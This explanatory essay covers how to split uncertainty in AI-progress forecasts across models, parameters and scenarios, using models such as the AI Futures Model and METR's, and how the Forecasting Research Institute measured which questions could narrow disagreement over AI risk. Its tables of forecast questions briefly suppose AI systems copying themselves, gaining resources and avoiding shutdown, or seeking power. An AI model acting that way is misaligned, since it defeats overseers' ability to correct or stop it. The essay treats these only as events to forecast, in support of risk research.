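Runs of one model under one scenario can differ because they use different values for the parameters, the numbers in the model's equations. Nobody knows the exact values of some parameters, such as how quickly research problems get harder, so modellers usually draw them at random from a plausible range and rerun the model for each draw, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. This doubt about parameters counts as model uncertainty. Runs can also differ because of chance events, such as an early discovery or a fire at a chip factory,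 which count as internal variability.

To separate the two, the analyst draws one set of parameters, runs the model on it many times with different chance events, and then draws the next set. Four models, three scenarios, 500 sets of parameters and 20 histories for each set make 120,000 runs. With equal weights, the total variance is the sum of four parts:

- internal variability: the variance between histories that share a model, a scenario and a set of parameters, averaged over all such groups
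- parameter uncertainty: the variance between sets of parameters, after averaging over histories, within each model and scenario
- structural uncertainty: the variance between the models' mean results, averaged over scenarios
- scenario uncertainty: the variance between the scenarios' mean results

Parameter and structural uncertainty together make up model uncertainty. (An average of 20 histories still contains a twentieth of the variance due to chance, which the analyst should subtract from the parameter part.)

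The climate formula treats leftover fluctuations within a model as natural variability. Applying that rule to existing models of AI progress would wrongly count the whole spread within each model as irreducible. Repeated runs of these models differ in parameters and not in chance events, so all of that spread comes from ignorance about the parameters.

The models also need a shared output variable, with one definition and one unit. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over a decade. Some are for US output, one is for world output and another is for productivity in 47 countries, so part of the spread comes from measuring different things. Ideally the variable has a value in every run and every year, as temperature does. The share of AI research tasks that AI can perform would qualify,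 as would the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into a score that analysts could later compare with real results.

### The nearest existing comparisons

No published study appears to have run several models of AI progress under shared scenarios. In the Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of AI's economic effects are hard to compare because they rest on different frameworks.

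*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025, RAND) comes close to carrying out half of the design. It uses Monte Carlo runs of one growth model from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In one, AI only assists people, and in the other, AI agents work on their own and can copy themselves. Simulated growth was 3.8 percentage points faster with agents. Because the study uses only one model, it can't show how much the result depends on the choice of equations.

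Analysts can also compare dates that modellers have already published. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews several earlier models alongside its own. The earlier models include Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added AI's effect on AI research. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation and the economy, has an online version that lets users change parameters and policies. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities.

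| Model | What arrives | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's | 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model, original inputs | AGI | 2040 |
| Full Takeoff Model, newer inputs | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE, median parameters | AGI | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, one author's parameters | Full automation of coding | Late 2030 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |

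The variance of these dates would mean little, because the models predict different milestones and assume different paths of computing power. The models are also related. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use a training requirement derived from the biological anchors method, and METR's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Like the first climate ensembles, this is an "ensemble of opportunity", made up of the models that happened to be available.

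### Inside the AI Futures Model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group's December 2025 model starts from the growth of a leading company's computing power and research staff. Its main measure of AI ability is "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

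As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the company's coding, so researchers can run experiments faster. AI also gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better and faster experiments make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. This feedback loop slows down because new ideas get harder to find and extra coding helps less once the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

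The outputs are dates for a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Later milestones are an AI that matches the best human researchers at research taste, and then superintelligence.

The December model uses METR's 80% time horizon to place the Automated Coder on the scale of effective compute. This horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long people take, that an AI completes 80% of the time. Past tests show how fast the horizon has been growing. Nobody has measured what horizon a system would need to replace a coding staff, so the modellers have to judge that, as well as whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last. AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

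### One model, several forecasts

METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and reports that changing one of them could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, tested a milder change. He kept his other estimates but made the doubling time constant instead of shrinking, which delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, it arrived in 2030.

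The speed of later progress depends on other guesses. If only research taste improves, the estimates of another author, Eli Lifland, give a median case in which each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and a feedback loop can take off without extra computing power.

The authors also adjust their results by intuition. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Kokotajlo moved it from 2029 to 2030. An ensemble should use the unadjusted results, because an analyst can't rerun an author's intuition under a different scenario. The adjustments are still useful because they show how much error the authors suspect the equations don't account for.

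Kokotajlo's median moved again, to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update that year added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the other uses the leading AI company's revenue. AI Futures Project found that all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, because the methods share most of the same model and the same people chose the parameters. The project says these people may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

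The same update specified that the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Earlier documents had implied that the authors allowed for slowdowns, although some authors had assumed there would be none. The model also now simulates the training of the leading AI system, so users can estimate the effect of a policy that reduces computing power. This makes the model easier to include in a comparison across scenarios.

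### The dispute over the earlier model

People had already argued about the shape of the time-horizon curve in the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's equations and code. In one version, the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, however short it is at the start. The modellers had put no range of uncertainty around the 10%.

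titotal also fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the past data. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Drawing thousands of parameter values for one curve would never have revealed the other, which is why the comparison needs several models as well as many runs of each. A third criticism was that the model did not fit the past. Run backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its own forecasters believed that AI tools had added between 3% and 30%.

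The AI Futures Project accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. It said a bug largely explained the poor fit to the past, and agreed that many curves fit the data. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

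The project still defended a curve that speeds up. It argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. That argument supports acceleration at some point, but it does not show that acceleration has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time. The project also replied more broadly that people have to make plans that depend on when AGI arrives, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone.

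AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than its old model did in the version where doubling times shrink. AI Futures Project attributes about one year of this difference to new parameter estimates, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and the other three to changes in how the model represents research, including a smaller boost from early automation. It says these modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

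### A model with eight parameters

METR's Thomas Kwa built the simpler model in about 15 hours, partly because the AI Futures Model was so sensitive to the time horizon. It has two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

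Human researchers work only on the tasks AI can't do. When f reaches 99%, they can concentrate on the last 1%, so L ÷ (1 − f) is 100 times L. The effect on progress is much smaller, because α is small. If α is 0.2, research speeds up by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

The date depends heavily on v. METR gives 1/v a range from 1.5 to 4.2. To take automation from 50% to 99%, effective compute has to grow about 1,000-fold at the low end of that range and about 240-million-fold at the high end. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, the smaller increase would take 2.7 years and the larger 7.5. Automation would shorten both times, while slower growth in computing power would lengthen them.

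The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date, but suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. These exceptions could account for much of the real uncertainty. All the simulations use the same path for computing power, so their spread leaves out a deliberate slowdown.

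### One economic model under three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute's model takes the opposite approach, running several scenarios through a single set of equations. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, how many new tasks appear for people, and how smoothly the labour market adjusts. In 2030, US output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

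Dividing the variance of these three results by source would attribute 100% of it to scenarios, because only one model was used. The same calculation on METR's simulations would attribute none of the variance to scenarios. Both results depend on how the studies were designed, so they don't show which source of uncertainty matters more.

A model's equations probably affect its results a great deal. Korinek and colleagues find that by 2030, AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks still limit research. They acknowledge that their model can't produce explosive growth because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. In most of METR's simulations, AI research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. The two results measure different quantities at different dates, but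 an analyst could connect the models by feeding the AI abilities from a timelines model into the economic one. Repeating this with several timelines models would show how much their differences affect the forecasts of growth and employment.

### How much of the spread each input explains

Dividing the variance between models and scenarios doesn't show which parameter inside a model researchers should study. Statisticians measure this with the first-order Sobol index. For an input X and an output Y, it is

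S_X = V(E[Y | X]) ÷ V(Y)

To calculate it, the analyst fixes X at one value, runs the model many times while the other inputs vary, and averages the results. The analyst then repeats this for many values of X. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance of Y, is the share of the variance due to X alone.

In the coding-uplift method, AI Futures Project assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months. If the present uplift were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the rise would take 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months.

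Arrival time here is the remaining distance, in doublings, divided by the speed, in doublings per year. Suppose a forecaster is unsure of both, independently, and that their natural logarithms have normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.8 for distance and 0.4 for speed. About two-thirds of the probability then lies within a factor of 2.2 of the median distance and within a factor of 1.5 of the median speed. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

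log time = log distance − log speed

The variances add up to 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Distance therefore has a Sobol index of 0.64 ÷ 0.80, or 80%, and speed has an index of 20%. Learning the exact speed would reduce the standard deviation of log time only from 0.89 to 0.8, while learning the exact distance would reduce it to 0.4.

When the output is measured in years instead of log years, the indices are 73% for distance and 14% for speed. The remaining 13% comes from their interaction, because an error in speed changes the output by more years when the distance is long. The same uncertainty therefore divides differently depending on the scale.

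METR has published something close to these indices. Its sensitivity analysis fixes each parameter in turn at a series of values, lets the others vary, and plots the median year of 99% automation. The median moves most with β and v, and only modestly with the rest. A Sobol index would use averages instead of medians and weight each value of the parameter by its probability.

Sobol indices also depend on the ranges people choose. METR notes that one researcher would set the lower limit of 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5. If the distribution kept its shape, this would cut the parameter's variance by about 40% and lower its index without any new experiment. Correlated inputs can also make first-order shares overlap. The AI Futures Model, for example, links the parameters for coding ability to those for research taste, so fixing one changes what the analyst should expect of the other.

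### Why arrival dates resist variance

Arrival dates can't be earlier than today, but they can be centuries away. At the end of 2025, Lifland's adjusted forecast had a median of mid-2032, with a 10th percentile 5 years earlier (mid-2027) and a 90th percentile more than 52 years later (2085). A few late runs can therefore determine most of the variance, even if the forecaster cares mainly about the next decade.

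Some runs may never reach the milestone, which leaves the variance undefined. If the analyst cuts the simulation off at a fixed year, the variance depends on the year chosen. Suppose 90% of runs reach AGI in 2035 and 10% never do. If the analyst records the second group as 2100, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 65², or about 380. Recording them as 2200 raises it to about 2,450, although the forecast hasn't changed.

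Using the logarithm of the time remaining reduces the influence of late dates. Lifland's three percentiles are about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the start of 2026. Their natural logarithms are 0.4, 1.9 and 4.1, so the gap between the upper two is 1.5 times the gap between the lower two, compared with ten times in years. Log time is still undefined for runs that never reach the milestone, and it exaggerates differences between very early runs, since the step from one month to one year counts as much as the step from one year to twelve.

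Log time also helps to interpret a forecast that moves later. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should narrow the forecast for the Automated Coder, AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might reduce its confidence, partly because the uncertainty would be spread over more years. If the median moves from 5 to 10 years away while the standard deviation of log time stays at 0.8, the central two-thirds of the distribution goes from about 2–11 years to about 4–22, doubling in width while the ratio between its ends stays the same.

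Quantiles, such as the median, can still be used when a few runs never reach AGI. If 10% of runs never do, the median is still an ordinary date. But quantiles don't add up the way variances do, so an analyst can't use them to divide the uncertainty into shares. The analyst can instead report how much the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles narrows when one input is fixed.

Every run can be included if the quantity being forecast is whether the milestone arrives by a fixed year. A run counts as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the variance can be split in the usual way. The result depends on the year chosen. In the AI Futures Project's later 2026 update, one forecaster gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Suppose a rival model gives 20% and 70%. Differences between the two forecasts then make up 17% of the variance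 for 2030 but only about 1% for 2035, so an analyst should calculate the shares for several years, including the one by which a decision has to be made.

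## Measuring whether an answer would narrow the disagreement

A sensitivity analysis can show that a forecast depends heavily on one input, but it can't show whether learning that input's value would bring two people who disagree about AI risk closer together, because they might both accept the value and draw different conclusions from it. To find out, researchers can ask people in advance how each possible answer would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2023 with two groups whose views on AI risk were about as far apart as it could find.

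### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already tried persuasion in a 2022 tournament, where specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI.

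Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. They recruited 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other 11 were concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom the organisers expected to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups does not show how far experts in general disagree.

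Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes, and asked for forecasts that took about an hour on four questions.

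The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The five-point fall overstates the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group stated them.

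Such stubbornness may be fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. Value of information, as they use the term, is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should shrink the disagreement between two people.

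Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" to the crux question. Each participant gave P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), the probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes. The organisers then calculated the probability if the answer is no:

P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) ÷ (1 − P(C))

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the study's data and code, gives the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve. She gave the catastrophe a 3% chance. She also gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the most expensive cyberattacks and that a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. If both happened, her estimate for the catastrophe would still be 3%, so the question has no value of information for her.

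For other cases, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

K(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new forecast q is from an old forecast p. If q is right, K is the expected improvement in score from replacing p with q, where the score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. The study uses base-10 logarithms.

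Suppose a forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and a yes answer a 35% chance. She would raise her forecast to 28% after a yes and lower it to 15.7% after a no. The divergences for these two updates are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045. The maximum possible value, from learning whether the catastrophe will happen, is the entropy of her forecast, 0.217 in the same units. The question's value is therefore about 2% of the maximum.

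Rosenberg and colleagues report this percentage because people whose forecasts are near zero can't expect them to move much. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, since a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. In absolute terms, a perfect answer is worth about 70 times as much to someone at 25% as to someone at 0.1%.

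For two people with forecasts a and b, the value of discrimination is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

Here a₁ and b₁ are their forecasts after a yes, and a₀ and b₀ are their forecasts after a no. The weight w combines their probabilities of yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back into a probability. A positive VOD marks a convergent crux, whose answer should narrow their disagreement, and a negative VOD marks a divergent crux.

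D simplifies to (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b), so a disagreement counts as large only if the gaps in probability and log odds are both large.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a nearly perfect crux. One person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because the first person gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

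### Which answers would move which group

None of the real questions came close to that. The table gives group medians for some of the most and least informative ones. The numbers in a row can come from different people, so they may not average out to the group's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Risk if yes / no, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / no, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
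| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
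| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics responded more to lethal technology and to AI visibly seeking power. Many doubted that anything could kill everyone quickly, so a weapon that could do so would matter to them, while a theoretical solution to alignment would not.

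Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers offered the median concerned participant 2.43% of the maximum value of information, and the question about superforecasters offered the median sceptic 1.15%. This is reasonable, because respected colleagues would presumably have a reason for changing their minds. But it doesn't help a funder much, because it doesn't show what evidence would persuade those colleagues.

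Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would speed up, whether government testing of AI systems would become compulsory, and whether AI would write several published review articles and top-ten phone apps. Several participants remarked that 4% annual growth would not be very unusual for the United States.

The best convergent crux for the most pairs was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In its quick and longer versions, this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

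| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Their gap is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to 30.3 after a yes and shrink to 19.2 after a no. The compromise probability of yes is 22.17%, and VOD comes to 5.35% of their present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.22 percentage points by taking 5.35% of 22.7. But VOD isn't measured in percentage points, and weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives an average fall of about 1.0 percentage point. By either calculation, one of the best questions the participants could find would leave about 95% of the gap in place on average.

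Most of the expected convergence between Blake and Yael comes from Yael becoming less worried if several years pass without evaluators finding these abilities. If evaluators did find the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more.

The rankings are less precise than their decimal places imply. The concerned group's median chance of a yes to the METR question was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, although the wording was almost the same. Rosenberg and colleagues also repeatedly resampled their samples of 11 at random to see how the rankings would change with a different mix of participants. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group. For the sceptics, the order of most questions was largely noise, and even their top question outranked each of the others in only about three-quarters of the resamples.

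Participants may also have imagined different events when they supposed the answer was yes. Someone who already fears AI might picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory test that only technically meets the definition. They would then report different updates even if they agreed about what each event would mean.

Group medians also hide disagreement about whether an answer would raise or lower concern. Some concerned participants said a yes on the METR question would worry them more, because it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Others said it would reassure them, because evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030. The split was even clearer on the question of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower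 it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign of dangerous systems to come.

Questions about 2030 do little to narrow the disagreement, partly because the two groups expect trouble in different centuries. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within a thousand years. But the concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100, compared with the sceptics' 7.6%. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the sceptics gave 20% and the concerned group 1%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force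 shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. If there is no sign of trouble by 2030, that would fit the sceptics' timetable and only mildly surprise the concerned group, many of whom didn't expect dangerous abilities that soon.

### Why the two sides must expect different answers

Simple algebra shows why a question that closes the gap is hard to find. Suppose A puts the risk at 20%, would move to 35% after a yes and 10% after a no, and gives yes a 40% chance. These numbers are consistent, because 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20. B puts the risk at 1%, would move to 5.5% after a yes and 0.5% after a no, and gives yes a 10% chance, which is also consistent.

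Now let q be the actual chance of a yes. On average, A's forecast after the answer will be q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀. A's present forecast is the same expression with A's own probability, c_A, in place of q. Subtracting one from the other gives

average change in A's forecast = (q − c_A) × (a₁ − a₀)

The same holds for B, so the expected gap is

expected gap = present gap + (q − c_A) × (a₁ − a₀) − (q − c_B) × (b₁ − b₀)

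If q is 25%, A's forecast falls by 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points and B's rises by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points, so the expected gap narrows from 19 points to 14.5.

A and B would predict different falls in the gap between their forecasts. If A is right that yes has a 40% chance, A's forecast won't change on average, B's will rise to 2.5%, and the gap will shrink to 17.5 points. If B is right that it has a 10% chance, B's forecast will stay at 1% on average, A's will drop to 12.5%, and the gap will shrink to 11.5 points. Both can welcome the answer, because each expects only the other's forecast to change on average.

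If the two people give yes the same probability and that probability is right, then q = c_A = c_B and both expected changes are zero. The expected gap then equals the present gap, however strongly the answer would affect either person. If they share a wrong probability, the gap may change on average, but neither has any reason to expect that. So, as far as they can tell, a crux can narrow the gap on average only if they give yes different probabilities.

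This result concerns the signed gap, A's forecast minus B's. The size of the gap can grow even when its signed average doesn't change. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10% and both give yes a 50% chance, but one would move to 15% after a yes and 5% after a no, while the other would do the opposite. They agree today but will be ten points apart whatever the answer. Similarly, because of the shape of the function D, a question to which both people give the same probability can never have a positive VOD. This fits the data on whether there will be an agreed theoretical solution to alignment. The median forecaster in each group gave it a 5% chance, and the question had a median VOD of −1.95% of the maximum.

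When a worried person and a sceptic expect different answers to a question, the answer will usually bring them closer only if the worried person gives bad news the higher probability. A participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30%, and would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Riley gave a halving a 20% chance. Claire, a sceptic whose forecast was practically zero and wouldn't change, gave it 1%. If the chance is lower than Riley thinks, Riley's forecast is more likely to rise, and the expected gap widens. At the compromise probability of about 5%, it grows from 30 points to about 33. This was the most divergent question in the study, and one on a set of proposed US AI policies had the same problem. The concerned group thought the policies would reduce the risk and gave them a 65% chance, against the sceptics' 15%.

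The formula also shows why the METR question closes so little of the gap. Yael's forecast would swing by 11.1 points depending on the answer, and she and Blake differ by 16.5 points on the probability of a yes. On average, Yael's forecast will fall by only 0.165 × 11.1, or 1.8 points, if Blake is right about that probability, and the gap will hardly change if Yael is right. To close half of a 20-point gap by moving one person, a question would need something like a 40-point swing and a 25-point difference on the probability of a yes.

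The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they "would already disagree less". The algebra supports this only when they agree about the likely answer. The invented pair disagree by 39 points about extinction because they disagree about explosive growth, so one answer could settle nearly everything. The participants found no such question that would be resolved by 2030, which is evidence that their disagreement has several causes, or causes that events before 2030 won't settle, such as the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

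Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to several answers at once, so the small effects of separate questions might add up. But these effects can't simply be summed, because the questions overlap. For example, AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is more likely in a world where AI can also write and release new AI software.

### Looking for better questions

The participants may not have thought of the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for better ones more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, starting with the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100.

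The interviewer then asked for events by an early date, often 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. An event counted if the interviewee thought it would be a sign of higher or lower risk, even if it wouldn't cause extinction. The interviewee picked the best one, made it more concrete and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated these steps for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of what follows.

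The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how much it would change their view. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The scores below are the average share of the maximum value of information for these superforecasters.

| Question | Score |
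|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms from many people in a country (2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (2030) | 1.68% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI that has sought power (2050) | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible (2030) | 1.37% |
| Best platform question: success in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |

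The question about freedoms has unusually concrete thresholds. Qualifying events include AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The platform questions are a fairly weak comparison, because McCaslin and colleagues chose them for their popularity, and people often forecast an event because it matters in itself, not because it predicts something else.

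The study's larger limitation is that it doesn't measure whether an answer would narrow the disagreement. All eight raters were relatively sceptical superforecasters, and their scores measure only how much they would learn. The experts tended to prefer questions about advanced abilities and successful alignment, while the superforecasters preferred concrete harms. Both groups valued some questions about concrete harm, so these may be the best place to look for a convergent crux. To test a candidate, researchers would have to ask both sides the same question and check whether they expect different answers.

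The method also takes a lot of labour, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing with shorter interviews and language models. Researchers could then screen many more questions for a positive VOD. The highest-scoring questions would need careful forecasts from new participants, because the top scores among hundreds of hasty answers will include many that are high only by chance.

### Changing a decision instead of a belief

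The discussion so far concerns beliefs, but in statistics and health economics, value of information usually relates to decisions. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) describes it as part of a decision-theoretic framework, in which information has an expected value to someone making a choice. An answer can be very valuable by one of these standards and have no value by the other.

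Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a government can prevent it with a delay that causes a loss of 5. The government gives equal weight to the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so its own estimate of the risk is 10.06%. The expected loss is 10.06 without the delay and 5 with it, so the government should delay.

If the government could first learn which estimate was right, it would delay only if that estimate was 20%. Half the time it would pay 5 for the delay, and half the time it would skip the delay and accept an expected loss of 0.12. The average is 2.56, so learning the answer is worth 5 − 2.56, or 2.44. That is the most the government should pay for research that would settle the matter.

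Now suppose another precaution, such as a reporting rule, would also prevent the catastrophe but cost only 0.1. Even the sceptics' expected loss is 0.12, so the government should adopt the rule whichever side is right, and the answer is worth nothing for that decision. The answer is also worth nothing for deciding on a delay that costs 25, because neither estimate would justify it.

| Cost of the precaution | Best choice now | Value of learning which estimate is right |
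|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Adopt it | 0 |
| 5 | Adopt it | 2.44 |
| 10.06 | Either | 4.97 |
| 15 | Do without it | 2.5 |
| 25 | Do without it | 0 |

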